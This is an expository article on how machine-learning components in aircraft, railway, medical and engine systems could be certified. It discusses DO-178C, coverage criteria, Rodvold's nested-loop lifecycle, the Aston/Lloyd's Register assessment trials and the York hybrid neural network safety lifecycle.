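# Process models for certifying machine-learning components in safety-critical systems

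## Why trained components do not fit the usual route to certification

Certification is a formal decision, by a public authority or an independent assessor, that a system meets the safety rules for its use. Aircraft equipment, railway signalling and many medical devices need some form of it before they enter service. If a system contains software, the decision depends largely on how developers built that software. Each industry has settled on process models, which define the order of development and assurance steps and the evidence each step must produce. Engineers wrote the established models for conventional programs, where people write down what the program should do before anyone codes it.

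Machine learning does not follow that order. An ML component gets its behaviour from data. It is usually a trained neural network and the code that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs. Developers collect examples and run an algorithm that adjusts the network until its outputs match the examples. They end up with a working component without having written down how it should reach its answers.

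### What an assessor decides, and on what evidence

American rules require aircraft equipment to perform its intended function under all foreseeable operating conditions. For simple systems, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies US aircraft, accepts exhaustive tests and direct inspection. According to the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), exhaustive testing of complex systems may be impossible because nobody can determine all the system's states, or impractical because it would take too many tests. Applicants may then use development assurance, which is planned, systematic work to show with adequate confidence that they have found and corrected their errors.

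The assessor judges a record of work as much as a product. The usual industry standard for aircraft software is DO-178C, known in Europe as ED-12C. The FAA accepted it as one means of compliance, though not the only one, in *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) did the same in *AMC 20-115D* (2017). The standard sets out objectives, activities that satisfy them, and descriptions of the evidence for each. An applicant plans the activities, carries them out, submits certain records and hands over the rest if the authority asks.

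*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) describes how other industries handle approval differently. A railway supplier needs an independent assessor's report before the authority will consider its application. A carmaker needs approval for a new vehicle model but does not need a certificate for each piece of equipment in it, and it follows the safety standard ISO 26262 voluntarily.

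### One function, down and up the V

The V-model is the conventional life cycle for developing safety-critical systems. The left arm of the V runs down from broad requirements to code, and the right arm runs up through the tests. Each level of testing checks the implementation against the specification at the same height on the left arm.

In a much simplified landing-gear warning, the system requirement, at the top left, is that a horn must sound if the crew is about to land with the wheels up. The software requirement below it specifies that the horn sounds when height is under 500 feet, airspeed is under 150 knots and the gear is not locked down. Designers then write low-level requirements, which specify details such as which altimeter supplies the height and what happens when a reading is missing. A programmer can write the code from these without guessing, and the main part of it is a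 single "if" statement with three conditions.

On the way up, testers check that statement against the low-level requirements, then the program on its target computer against the software requirement, and finally the horn in an aircraft against the system requirement. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) describes this work, verification, as checking whether the developers are building the system right. Validation checks whether they are building the right system. The program could pass every verification test and still fail validation if, for example, a pilot in a simulator found that a horn at 500 feet leaves too little time to lower the wheels.

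Traceability connects the two arms. Engineers record links from each requirement to the design and code that implement it and the tests that verify it. They also trace each piece of code back to the requirement behind it, so that no code is included without a reason.

Structural coverage, a measure of how much of the code the tests have exercised, serves the same purpose. Testers write tests from the requirements, then check which parts of the code those tests reached. In the gear warning, one test with all three conditions true runs every statement, which gives statement coverage. A second test in which the horn stays silent gives decision coverage, since the "if" has now gone both ways. The strictest measure, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), requires testers to show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. That takes four tests, one with all the conditions true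 and one for each condition with only that condition false. A decision like this one with *n* conditions needs *n* + 1 tests, compared with 2ⁿ to test every combination.

Suppose a programmer has left in a branch, written for another aircraft type, that mutes the horn during test flights. No requirement covers the branch, so no test reaches it, and the coverage report shows a gap. Someone then has to add the missing requirement or delete the branch. According to an FAA report on object-oriented software, the two purposes of coverage analysis are to measure how complete the requirement-based tests are and to help show that the software has no unintended function.

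### Assurance levels

Safety engineers first classify how severe the effects of a function's failure would be, because a flight control system calls for more effort than a landing gear horn. The class sets a limit on how often the failure may happen and an assurance level, which is the grade of rigour required. The table combines the FAA's severity classes and limits with the matching DO-178C levels listed by Rapita Systems, a supplier of software testing tools.

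| Level | Failure condition | Typical effect | Allowed average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, normally loss of the aircraft | On the order of 10⁻⁹ or less |
| B | Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin; serious or fatal injury to a few people | On the order of 10⁻⁷ or less |
| C | Major | Significant loss of safety margin; possible injuries | On the order of 10⁻⁵ or less |
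| D | Minor | Slight loss of safety margin; slightly more work for the crew | On the order of 10⁻³ or less |

Level C has 62 objectives, level B has 69 and level A has 71. Level C requires statement coverage, level B adds decision coverage, and level A adds MC/DC.

The International Federation of Airworthiness derives the strictest figure from an overall target of less than one accident per 10 million hours. If a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could kill people, each is allowed a hundredth of that rate, or 10⁻⁹ per hour.

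These rates apply to failure conditions of whole systems. *AFE 87* (Redman, Ward and Carrico, 2020), the report of an aviation industry project on machine learning, points out that software has no failure rate of its own in the calculation. Safety engineers instead assume that the work required at each level has removed the design errors that matter. Measuring the rate would be impractical, since a single computer would need about 114,000 years to run for a billion hours.

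IEC 61508, the general standard for safety functions in industrial electronics, has four safety integrity levels (SILs), of which SIL 4 is the strictest. Engineers choose the level according to how much risk the function must remove. The level determines the target for dangerous failures and the techniques recommended for software. Railway engineers use the same scale with SIL 0 added below SIL 1, and Delseny and colleagues found that the railway software standard recommended artificial intelligence only at SIL 0.

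### The same warning with a trained network

Height and speed only roughly indicate that an aircraft is landing. Suppose the designers replace those two conditions with a network that takes images from a nose camera and outputs whether a runway lies ahead.

Such a network consists of layers of nodes. Each node takes inputs *a*₁ … *a*ₙ and outputs φ(*w*₁*a*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*a*ₙ + *b*), where *w*₁ … *w*ₙ are weights, *b* is a constant and φ is a simple function, often one that replaces negative sums with zero. In training, an algorithm runs labelled images through the network, measures the error with a loss function and adjusts the weights and constants in small steps to reduce the error.

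At the top of the V, the designers can still require the network to recognise a runway in, say, 99 of 100 images taken by day within three miles. The difficulty is lower down, where somebody has to specify what a runway looks like in pixels. Redman and colleagues raise the same difficulty with pedestrians and cars. If anyone could write that specification, a programmer could code it and the designers would not need a network.

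Delseny and colleagues suggest that developers could treat the training data as detailed requirements, and perhaps the network's structure and parameters as well. Treating the data this way is a fair description of training, because the labelled images determine what the network will treat as a runway. But the images are only examples, and a specification also has to cover the cases nobody photographed. If all the images come from dry days, a reviewer has to notice that rain is missing. Redman and colleagues concluded in 2020 that a training set was not an adequate substitute for a specification, because it may be incomplete and nothing guarantees that it represents the inputs the component will receive. Human review is also less reliable for images than for written requirements, because changes too slight for a person to see can change the network's output.

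The other half of the suggestion is circular. Testers can and should confirm that the program on board contains the same weights as the trained model, because conversion to aircraft hardware can reduce accuracy. A match shows that the copy is faithful, whether or not the network is correct. Engineers can print out every weight, but no single weight represents asphalt or a painted centreline, and none corresponds to a requirement, so they cannot trace the implementation back to its requirements.

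Code coverage is still easy to measure for a neural network, but it is no longer informative. The code that runs a network is mostly a loop of multiplications and additions, so one image exercises nearly all of it. A handful of images can satisfy even the strictest criterion, and they would do so just as well if the weights were random. Some researchers instead measure neuron coverage, the fraction of a network's neurons that a test set activates. Redman and colleagues reviewed this idea and its variants and found that each study had its own criterion, with little connection to established ones. They had no more confidence in code coverage of the engine that executes the network, which they compared to judging an operating system by how thoroughly the host program underneath it had been tested. A joint American and European committee has since worked through the aviation standards to list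 such gaps.

Mathematical proof helps where engineers can write down the property they want. Researchers used a method called Reluplex to prove properties of a small collision-avoidance network for unmanned aircraft, with five numerical inputs and 300 hidden nodes. One of these properties was that the network gives no unnecessary advice to turn. By 2020 one successor to Reluplex had run up to 200 times faster, and another was 20 times faster than that, so network size is becoming less of an obstacle. The missing specification is harder to overcome, because nobody can write a formula for "there is a runway in this image".

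A network also makes mistakes in ordinary operation, even when the code is correct and the hardware works. This undermines the assumption that careful development leaves no significant errors. Duplicate computers, a standard remedy for hardware faults, do not prevent these mistakes, because two copies of the same network will misread the same image. Delseny and colleagues argue that the right response depends on how the network's own uncertainty compares with the risk that the system can accept. If the uncertainty is much larger, a stricter process does not help, and the designers need an independent safeguard elsewhere in the system. If it is much smaller, the existing standards are sufficient. If the two are similar, the designers have to count the network's errors and the engineers' errors together.

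### Three data sets and two meanings of "validation"

Because so much depends on the data, developers split it into three sets. They use the training set to adjust the weights, and the validation set to compare candidate networks and choose settings such as the number of layers. They hold back the test set until the end to estimate generalisation, which is how well the network performs on inputs it was not trained on.

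Training reduces the average loss over the *n* training examples, (1/*n*) Σ *L*(*f*(*x*ᵢ), *y*ᵢ), where *f*(*x*ᵢ) is the network's output for image *x*ᵢ and *y*ᵢ is the correct label. Performance in service depends on the expected loss over all the inputs the component will meet, E[*L*(*f*(*X*), *Y*)]. A network can bring its average training loss close to zero by fitting accidental features of the training images and still have a high expected loss in service.

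The test set gives a fair estimate of the network's error rate in operation only if the developers have not used it to make choices about the network and its images resemble those in operation. Even then, its size limits how low an error rate the developers can claim. If a network gets all of 10,000 independent test images right, they can say with 95 per cent confidence that its error rate is below about 3 in 10,000. A camera may deliver that many images in a few minutes, so a network within this limit could still average almost three errors in that time.

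Safety engineers use "validation" to mean checking that a product serves its intended use, while machine-learning developers usually mean scoring models on the validation data set. Redman and colleagues warn against confusing the two, yet in their own process flow they name the three data sets training, test and verification, and a few steps later tell developers to feed "validation data" to the target hardware. A good score on validation data is no evidence that a product serves its intended use. It is weak evidence even that the network generalises, because the developers chose the network that did best on the same images.

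### Frozen models, safety cases and two kinds of evidence

Most proposals for certifying ML components assume a frozen model, whose parameters do not change in service. Assessors can then tie their decision to one identifiable set of weights. Redman and colleagues expected the first safety-critical applications in aviation to use frozen models. They recommended that developers who want a model to learn from in-service data retrain it on the ground, verify it again and have it recertified before it flies.

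The remaining question is what kind of evidence should persuade an assessor. Process-based evidence shows that the developers followed the right steps. For the runway network, it might include records that two people labelled each image independently and that nobody opened the test set early. Product-based evidence, such as the error rate in rain or the results of flight trials, shows how the finished component behaves.

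According to a white paper by Delseny and colleagues, most current certification standards are process-based. Alternatively, an applicant could demonstrate that the product has a fixed set of properties. The FAA has explored this with three "overarching properties": the defined behaviour is the behaviour wanted, the implementation matches it, and anything extra in the implementation causes no unacceptable harm. It is difficult to prove that a chosen set of properties covers everything certification is meant to secure, and Delseny and colleagues expected the two approaches to be combined.

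A safety case is one way to combine them. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Its writers break that claim into smaller ones, for instance that the test images represent the airports served, until specific evidence can support each one. Redman and colleagues saw promise in this for machine learning, but noted that industry had no accepted method for justifying the level of confidence placed in such an argument. Process evidence for a conventional program is convincing in large part because a reader can trace it to a line of code. Networks don't allow this tracing, and safety researchers disagree about how much process evidence is worth without it.

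## The nested-loop model and the first assessment guidelines

In the 1990s many neural networks came with little evidence of how they had been developed. Senyard, Kazmierczak and Sterling (2003) found that developers had built many of the applications in the research literature by trial and error. Success achieved this way is hard to repeat unless the organisation has experienced people and disciplined habits. Paven (1996), in a master's thesis at Aston University in Birmingham, found that assessors had no established method for verifying or validating systems that contained neural networks, mainly because existing methods ignored the differences between neural networks and conventional software.

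Two proposals from the end of the decade addressed this. *Practical Assessment of Neural Network Applications* (Nabney, Paven and colleagues, 1997) reported on guidelines for assessors that Aston had drawn up with Lloyd's Register, a company that assesses and certifies safety-related systems. *A Software Development Process Model for Artificial Neural Networks in Critical Applications* (David Rodvold, 1999) proposed a process for developers.

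### Rodvold's six phases

Rodvold presented the model in a six-page conference paper and later wrote about medical networks. Rodvold (2001), in *Introduction to artificial neural networks for physicians*, addressed doctors at a time when products based on the technology were starting to appear. The 1999 model has six phases, which Zhang and Li (2019), in *Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software*, list in their review of 83 papers:

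1. Set the requirements and goals.
2. Choose the training data and the test data.
3. Choose the network's architecture.
4. Train the network.
5. Test it.
6. Hand it over for the customer to accept and use.

Suppose a shipping company wants earlier warning of engine trouble. A network will estimate how hot a healthy engine's exhaust should be from the engine's speed and load and the air and seawater temperatures. A conventional program will warn the crew when the measured temperature is well above the estimate. In the first phase, the developer writes down what the estimate is for, which engine and waters it covers, and how accurate it must be, say within 10 °C in at least 99 of 100 readings.

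Some of this has to be provisional, because nobody knows how accurate a network can be before training one. *Redes Neurais Artificiais em Sistemas Críticos quanto à Segurança* (Comerlato, 2002) describes how Peterson dealt with this problem in 1993. Peterson separated constraints that developers can fix in advance, such as the input format, from goals that they may not reach. Developers would write the full specification at the end, recording what the finished network does and the limits of its acceptable behaviour, and then validate the network against it.

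This approach would give users an honest description of the network, but it would be much less useful to an assessor, because any network matches an accurate description of itself. Someone therefore has to set a minimum requirement before training starts. Nabney and colleagues would derive it from the safety argument and a cost-benefit analysis, then make the specification more precise once a feasibility study has shown what the network can achieve.

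In the second phase the developer selects readings from past voyages and divides them into training and test data. Peterson wanted more examples in regions where the output changes quickly, and a record of each data set's source and processing. According to Comerlato, Bedford, Morgan and Austin proposed requirements for a certification standard in 1996 and asked for a traceable link between the training data and the high-level specification. Such a link would restore a little of the traceability that networks lose. For example, an assessor who reads that the network must work in seawater up to 32 °C could ask to see the readings from water that warm.

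Architecture means the number of layers and nodes and the connections between them. A network with too few nodes cannot represent the relationship, and one with too many may generalise badly. Comerlato knew of no rule for the right number of nodes, so developers find it by experiment. Most training algorithms settle on a solution close to their starting point, which may be a poor one. Nabney and colleagues consider it important to run the training several times from different random starting weights.

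Testing measures the error on the data that the developer held back in the second phase. Bedford's group thought that tests should count for more with networks than with conventional programs, provided the tests cover the input space adequately. A program can behave differently at any single value, whereas a network's output changes gradually between test cases, so testers have better grounds for assuming that the cases in between are safe. For the exhaust network, with four inputs, ten values of each make 10,000 combinations, which is manageable. For 40 inputs, the same grid would need 10⁴⁰ tests. The argument is reasonable for the small networks common in the 1990s but does not carry over to a network that reads camera images.

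Peterson thought that in the last phase, acceptance, a demonstration on new data would persuade customers most, perhaps on data of their own. Testing on the customer's data is also good statistical practice, because the developer cannot have tuned the network to data that only the customer had.

### Which loop to go back to

Rodvold arranged the work as nested loops. Zhang and Li list the phases without describing the loops, but the dependencies between phases suggest how they nest. Training depends on the architecture, which depends on the data, which depends on the requirements. On this reading, training is the innermost loop and requirements the outermost, and a developer who returns to an outer loop has to repeat everything inside it.

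The table shows this for each loop. Rodvold's model relied heavily on documenting each phase, and the last column, also a reconstruction, lists records that would let an assessor retrace the work.

| Loop, from the inside out | Reason to go round again | What ends the loop | Work to repeat | Record for the assessor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | A run settles on a poor solution | New starting weights bring no further improvement | Training | Settings and results of every run |
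| Architecture | Even the best runs have too large an error | A network meets the target on the validation data | Architecture, training | Networks tried and the reason for the choice |
| Data | Errors cluster in conditions with few examples | The network meets the target on unused test data | Data, architecture, training, testing | Origin, selection and processing of each data set |
| Requirements | No network can meet the target, or the customer rejects the result | The customer accepts the network | Everything | Each version of the requirements, with reasons for changes |

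Suppose the shipping company's developer has 20,000 readings and holds back 2,000 of them for testing. The trained network is within 10 °C on 1,920 of the 2,000, or 96 per cent, which is below its target of 99 per cent. The overall figure doesn't show which loop to return to, so the developer sorts the 80 misses by condition. The test data includes 100 readings from seawater above 28 °C, to cover the tropics, and these account for 62 of the misses. On the other 1,900 readings the network misses 18 times, which narrowly meets the target.

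The company had few tropical voyages on record, and after the developer set aside 100 warm-water readings for the test, only 40 remained for training. More training runs would not help, so the developer has to go back to the data loop and collect readings from more warm-water voyages. The requirements stay the same, and the architecture may be adequate, but the developer has to check the architecture again with the enlarged data and then repeat the training and the test. The test also needs fresh readings, because the developer has already used the old ones to make a decision about the network.

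Other patterns of error call for different responses. If one training run ends with a much larger error than the others, the developer discards it and stays in the innermost loop. If every run fits even the training data badly, the network may be too small, and the architecture has to change. If the engine runs at different temperatures in identical recorded conditions, perhaps because fuel quality varies and no sensor measures it, no architecture can meet the target. The developer then has to reopen the requirements and ask for another sensor or a looser limit, and safety engineers have to work out how a looser limit would affect the warning.

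Repeating the loops many times weakens the test. A network that is accurate on 98.5 per cent of readings over the long run falls short of the target, but on 2,000 random test readings it has about a 3.5 per cent chance of missing 20 or fewer and so passing by luck. A developer who keeps changing the network and retesting it gets a new chance each time. In ten independent attempts with networks of this accuracy, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.965¹⁰, or about 30 per cent. The real figure would be lower, because networks tested on the same readings share many of their errors. An assessor still needs to know how many attempts came before the successful one, and only the records of the earlier loops contain that number.

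An error target also does not specify which errors are dangerous. An exhaust estimate that is 15 °C too low may cause a false alarm, but one that is 15 °C too high could hide an overheating engine. *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks* (Kurd and Kelly, 2003) cites Rodvold's model when criticising network lifecycles for not providing for hazard analysis.

### Guidelines for people who assess software

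The Aston and Lloyd's Register team wanted people trained to assess conventional software to be able to assess neural networks too. They limited the work to classification (sorting inputs into categories) and regression (estimating a number), and to two types of network: the multilayer perceptron, an ordinary network of layered nodes, and the radial basis function network, whose nodes respond to how close an input is to a stored point. They estimated that 70 to 80 per cent of applications in process modelling, monitoring and control were of this kind. In another Aston thesis, Fischer (1997) studied how developers could obtain a safety case for neural network software and kept to the same two types. Fischer left out recurrent networks, which feed their outputs back in as inputs, because they raise notoriously difficult problems.

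Nabney and colleagues divided the problem by comparing a network with a compiled program. The software that trains and runs the network resembles a compiler, training resembles compilation, and the finished weights resemble machine code. The training and running software is conventional, fairly small and simple, and assessors can examine it with existing methods. Only the weights are specific to the application, and people cannot interpret them with any precision, so assessors must use statistical methods to assess what the network has learned. Nabney and colleagues thought this might even be an advantage, because safety cases usually set limits on the probability of failure. The comparison fails in one respect, because engineers can check machine code against its source program, but training data is an incomplete specification.

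Under the guidelines, assessors check whether the developers worked in a controlled and planned way, and whether the network passed its tests and complies with its specification. Nabney and colleagues thought neither check was enough on its own. Developers can mostly choose their own methods under the guidelines.

The lifecycle behind the guidelines also has six steps:

1. Define the problem and how to measure success.
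2. Collect data.
3. Analyse the data, looking for missing and corrupt values and choosing useful features.
4. Develop models.
5. Integrate the chosen model with other software.
6. Operate and maintain it, with continued validation and retraining.

At several points, developers can return to an earlier step if they need more data. Rodvold's architecture, training and testing phases correspond roughly to the fourth step, in which developers train simple models as benchmarks alongside more complex ones. These benchmarks also help an assessor, because if a linear model does as well as the network, the developers should have to explain why they need a network.

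Nabney and colleagues paid more attention to data, whose collection and pre-processing can take up to 40 per cent of development time. For them, data also included prior knowledge, such as limits on a variable or an expectation that the output should change smoothly. Developers can test such assumptions once they have stated them formally.

The two lifecycles differ most at the end. Rodvold's stops at acceptance and use, while Nabney and colleagues expected developers to keep validating the model in operation and to retrain it when necessary, so the model in use might no longer be the frozen one that an assessor examined.

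### Data under document control

Since the data determines how the network behaves, Nabney and colleagues considered it part of the program and wanted developers to control it like other project documents. In a conventional project, every version of a document has an identifier, developers record a reason for each change, and old versions stay available. An assessor of the exhaust network could then ask for the exact 18,000 readings used to produce a particular set of weights.

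Developers must also record their random seeds, the numbers a computer uses to generate the starting weights and divide the data. Without them, nobody can repeat the training and confirm the result. Twenty years later, Zhang and Li reviewed studies from 2011 to 2018 and found little effort to ensure repeatability.

Because well-controlled data can still be bad, Nabney and colleagues also wanted it to be of good quality and representative of the problem, but they knew of few objective tests for either property. On some points an assessor could only check that the developers had followed rules of thumb and accepted good practice. The team thought this undesirable for applications that need the highest integrity. They also pointed out that engineers already work this way with conventional controllers, which they design from an approximate model of the machine, leaving large margins to allow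 for the inaccuracy.

### Watching for unfamiliar inputs

Some gaps in the data appear only in service, and Nabney and colleagues called for safety-critical applications to be monitored for novel inputs. Networks are usually much more accurate when they interpolate between examples than when they extrapolate beyond them. The usual definition of interpolation is that a new input lies inside the region containing the training data, but this works badly with more than one input variable. For example, if all the exhaust readings came from either low speed with low load or high speed with high load, a reading at medium speed and load would lie between the two groups, but the network would have no examples near it.

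Nabney and colleagues therefore defined interpolation as operating where the training data is dense, and extrapolation as operating where it is sparse. One simple estimate of the density at an input *x* is *p*(*x*) = (1/*n*) Σ *k*(*x* − *x*ᵢ), where *x*₁ … *x*ₙ are the training inputs and *k* is a function that is highest at zero and decreases with distance. A monitor calculates *p*(*x*) for each new input and warns the crew when it is below a threshold.

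The same monitor can reveal slower changes. Most networks depend on the process producing the data staying the same. If 1 per cent of readings fell below the developer's threshold during development, and 8 per cent fall below it after a year at sea, the engine or its sensors have probably changed.

Error bars provide another warning. They give a range of likely values around each output, and a wide range means the network is uncertain. One type, Bayesian error bars, accounts for how the weights would have differed with another sample of training data, and its width is related to the density of the data.

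The density monitor will not detect errors that a network can make on inputs that resemble its training data. Density is also much harder to estimate for images, because even ordinary images with thousands of pixels are far apart from one another.

### The Questar sleep monitor

Nabney and colleagues tried the guidelines on two real projects with software assessors from Lloyd's Register. The first was Questar, a diagnostic aid that Oxford University had developed with Oxford Instruments and that clinicians were already using. Questar detects sleep disorders by analysing an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity. It scores every second of a night's recording in ten seconds, whereas an expert takes about an hour to score the night by hand in 30-second intervals. Questar's radial basis function networks sort the signal into three classes, which the software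 converts to a wakefulness score between −1 and 1.

The assessors praised the testing. The developers had compared Questar with hand-scored records on 7,200 test samples and had run diagnostic tests under clinical conditions. They had also used 30 years of clinical experience to select features, searched systematically for the right network size, and kept script files that made every experiment repeatable.

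The documents were less complete. The developers wrote a functional specification early but set the performance targets only at the end of the project, when they already knew how the network performed and could choose targets it would meet. They agreed that earlier targets would have been useful. They also had not explicitly defined the system's users and scope, and had kept no record of their reviews with users.

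Also, no one had asked clinicians how much harm each kind of mistake would do, so the developers could not work out the best choice. In a simplified case with two classes, the network might give a 30 per cent probability that the patient is awake, which makes "asleep" the likelier answer. But if missing a spell of wakefulness does four times as much harm as wrongly reporting one, the expected harm is 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 for answering "asleep" and 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 for answering "awake", so the software should report "awake".

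The most worrying findings for safety concerned unfamiliar data. Questar tended to classify novel inputs as wakefulness. This was a known problem, but the product had no monitor for such inputs. The developers had constructed error bars, but these did not generalise well either. Nobody had analysed the effect of different types of EEG recorder, so a hospital with an untested type might see a sleeping patient reported as awake, with no warning from the software. Testing on 7,200 samples would not reveal this problem if they all came from similar recorders.

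### The engine management prototype

The second project was at an early stage. Aston was working with a manufacturer of engine management systems, which control ignition timing and fuel injection. These systems usually take their settings from look-up tables indexed by variables such as load, speed and engine temperature. Engineers fill the tables through laborious experiments on a running engine. They typically divide each variable into 16 bands, so a table with three variables has 4,096 cells. They can measure only a fraction of these and estimate the rest by simple linear interpolation, which makes the settings change abruptly in places. The partners wanted to replace the interpolation with a neural network and had shown on part of the problem that this was feasible.

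The assessors found the technical standard high, especially in the work on error bars. The specification again lacked full performance requirements, and the core objectives had no order of priority. Priorities matter because engine settings trade off performance, emissions, economy and driveability, and the priorities affect which errors the training should penalise most. The developers had left their early findings about the data in various notebooks. The assessors also had difficulty tracing design features to the requirements.

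They also questioned the measure the developers had trained the network to minimise, the sum of squared errors, Σ (*y*ᵢ − *f*(*x*ᵢ))². This is the right measure if random errors in the measurements follow a bell curve of the same width everywhere. If the width σᵢ varies from one measurement to another, the best-fitting network is the one that minimises Σ (*y*ᵢ − *f*(*x*ᵢ))² / σᵢ². For example, if measurements are three times as noisy at high load as at low load, the high-load ones should count for a ninth as much, but the plain sum gives them equal weight. The developers had not investigated whether the noise was constant, or how sensitive the network was to that assumption.

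### What the trials left open

Both projects had neglected documentation, specification and the testing of assumptions. Nabney and colleagues attributed this to the difficulty of specifying iterative work in advance, the lack of standards, and the large share of development done by academics with little experience of commercial software. They expected the problems to be temporary. They thought assessors should be able to verify and validate a methodically developed network about as effectively as conventional software.

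Two projects are weak evidence for that conclusion. One was a diagnostic aid and the other an unfinished prototype, and neither specification included a quantitative target for verifying the network. Both lead engineers found the procedure convincing, but Nabney and colleagues counted them among Britain's leading developers, so an average project would have been a harder test.

The guidelines also had no equivalent of assurance levels, so an assessor could not tell how much more evidence an engine controller needed than a sleep monitor. The team said it was working on safety integrity levels and on networks that control a machine in a closed loop, where each output affects the next input. Comerlato reviewed these and other proposals in 2002 and found that none explicitly set out how to fit verification, validation and safety analysis into a network's lifecycle. Comerlato proposed a lifecycle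 that would do so. In the same year, *Verification & Validation Of Neural Networks For Aerospace Systems* (Mackall, Nelson and Schumman, 2002) addressed the subject for NASA.

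## The York safety lifecycle for hybrid neural networks

Zeshan Kurd, Tim Kelly and Jim Austin of the University of York built safety analysis into a neural network lifecycle in a series of papers between 2003 and 2007. They observed that industry used neural networks mostly in advisory roles and left the final decision to something else when a mistake could be serious. They thought developers had concentrated on making networks more accurate and neglected the argument that the networks were safe. Some developers, for example, had combined several differently trained networks and reached very low error rates, but an assessor could still analyse each network only as a black box.

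### Objections to the nested-loop model

The group criticised Rodvold's nested-loop model for relying on a complete specification at the start. They considered this unrealistic because people mostly train networks when they cannot fully describe the behaviour they want. Rodvold's model partly addresses this problem if its outermost loop leads back to the requirements, because the first specification can then be provisional.

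They also complained that the model concentrates on properties such as memory use and response time instead of constraining the network's output. A developer could correct this without changing the phases. For the ship's exhaust network, the requirements could limit how far the estimate may exceed the true temperature, and the tests could check that limit. Timing also affects safety, since a controller can do harm by responding too late. The York group's list of faults includes running out of memory and missing a deadline.

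Their third complaint was that the model depends on documenting every phase. The group regarded such process-based evidence as weak, because a record that a step took place does not explain how the step made the network's behaviour safer. They cited an earlier set of certification requirements for neural networks, which covered matters such as team management and formal methods for writing the code but tied none of them to a particular hazard. Kurd and Kelly accepted that formal languages might reduce coding faults, and the group would accept process evidence where developers can name the safety concern it addresses.

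Some of the nested-loop records would meet that test, but minutes showing that a review meeting took place would not. The count of failed attempts, for example, helps in judging whether a network passed by luck. The group also believed that standards were moving towards excluding process-based arguments. That was too optimistic for civil aviation, which still relies on them heavily.

The remaining objection was that lifecycles such as Rodvold's had no hazard analysis. Developers could easily treat the network as a black box and analyse what harm a wrong output would do. They could not extend this analysis to the inside of an ordinary network, whose individual weights have no meaning, so the York group decided to change the network itself.

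### The safety criteria

In 2003 Kurd and Kelly set out the claims that a safety case for a neural network would have to support, using goal structuring notation, a type of diagram that breaks a main claim into smaller ones. The main claim, G1, is that the network is acceptably safe to perform a specified function in a safety-critical setting. The table lists the four criteria that support G1, in the form the group used later, and the faults each one addresses.

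| Criterion | Requirement | Faults addressed | Possible support |
|---|---|---|---|
| G2 | The network represents a safe mapping from inputs to outputs | Wrong weights; unsuitable structure; nodes that activate when they should not; missing or misplaced connections | Analysis of what each part of the network does |
| G3 | Its behaviour is predictable and repeatable | Learning that turns a safe output into a hazardous one; growth beyond the available memory; slower responses; training examples that the network fails to learn | Limits on what learning may change |
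| G4 | It tolerates faults in its inputs | Inputs outside the valid region | Detection and suppression of such inputs |
| G5 | It does not create hazardous outputs | Any fault that makes the output hazardous, whatever the cause | Monitors or limits on the output |

The 2003 version of G2 required a "correct" mapping, and the group later changed this to a "safe" one. Developers can't show that a mapping is correct without knowing the whole target function, which they usually don't know. To show that it is safe, they need to know which outputs would be dangerous in which circumstances.

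Kurd and Kelly wanted developers to meet G2 by linking the network's parameters to meaningful descriptions of its behaviour. They thought black-box methods, such as varying the inputs and watching the outputs, would not be enough. They were less strict about G5, for which an output monitor might be enough, and they made G4 optional if developers can guarantee the inputs by other means.

G3 matters most for networks that continue to learn in service, because a frozen model cannot lose what it has learned. The York group wanted networks to adapt after certification, for instance to engine wear. The weights would then change, so an assessor would have to approve limits on the network's behaviour.

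### Rules inside the network

The group proposed a hybrid network, which stores its knowledge as rules that people can read. In *Using Safety Critical Artificial Neural Networks in Gas Turbine Aero-Engine Control*, Kurd and Kelly (2005) tried this on a computer model of the Rolls-Royce Spey jet engine. The British defence company QinetiQ supplied the model and funded the work.

The network had to set the angle of the inlet guide vanes, which turn the incoming air to meet the compressor blades at a suitable angle. If the angle is wrong, the airflow may stall or surge, and a surge can cause a loss of thrust or destroy the engine. The conventional controller uses only the speed of the high-pressure shaft. It sets the vanes to 32° when the speed is below 78 per cent and to 10° when it is above 91 per cent, and varies the angle linearly in between.

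A hybrid network can represent this as rules such as "if the speed is low, set the vanes to 32°". "Low" is a fuzzy set, so a speed can belong to it to any degree between 0 and 1. For inputs *x*₁ … *x*ₙ, rule *i* outputs *y*ᵢ = *a*ᵢ₀ + *a*ᵢ₁*x*₁ + … + *a*ᵢₙ*x*ₙ. The basic network combines the rules as a weighted average, Σ *w*ᵢ*y*ᵢ / Σ *w*ᵢ, where *w*ᵢ is the degree to which rule *i* applies. If a speed is "medium" to degree 0.2 and "high" to degree 0.6, and the two rules give 26° and 18°, the output is (0.2 × 26 + 0.6 × 18) / 0.8 = 20°.

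Six layers of nodes perform this calculation. Every adjustable number belongs to a particular rule, either as an edge of a fuzzy set or as one of the coefficients *a*. Engineers can therefore turn rules into a network, train it, and read out the changed rules. For the safety-critical version, Kurd and Kelly replaced the weighted average with a transition between neighbouring rules and made it possible to limit the transition's slope. *Using fuzzy self-organising maps for safety critical systems* (Kurd and Kelly, 2007) presented this kind of constrained network as a way to support analytical certification arguments while keeping useful performance.

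### The lifecycle, step by step

Developers insert rules into a network, train it and extract the rules it has learned. They then revise these rules, insert them again and let the network continue learning within fixed limits. The York group drew the lifecycle as a W because the work moves from readable rules down to neural learning and back up twice.

The initial requirements are deliberately incomplete, and experts write down what they already know. In the engine study, Kurd and Kelly could take the input and output from the certified controller. Before writing any rules, they carried out a preliminary hazard identification that treated the network as a black box. They applied guide words such as "more", "less", "no" and "reverse" to the vane angle and its rate of change, and asked what each deviation would do to the engine. Too large an angle, for example, could cause a stall or surge,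 overheat the turbine blades or make a shaft turn too fast.

They then wrote two initial rules, one giving 32° at low speeds and one giving 10° at very high speeds, and left the middle of the schedule for the network to learn. Next, they carried out a functional hazard analysis, applying the guide words to each rule and converting the answers into limits. The low-speed rule had to give a constant angle between 25.3° and 32°. The engine model only keeps the angle between 0° and 40°, which is too loose for a controller that learns. An angle of 32° is normal at low speed, but at very high speed it is more than twice the largest angle the limits allow.

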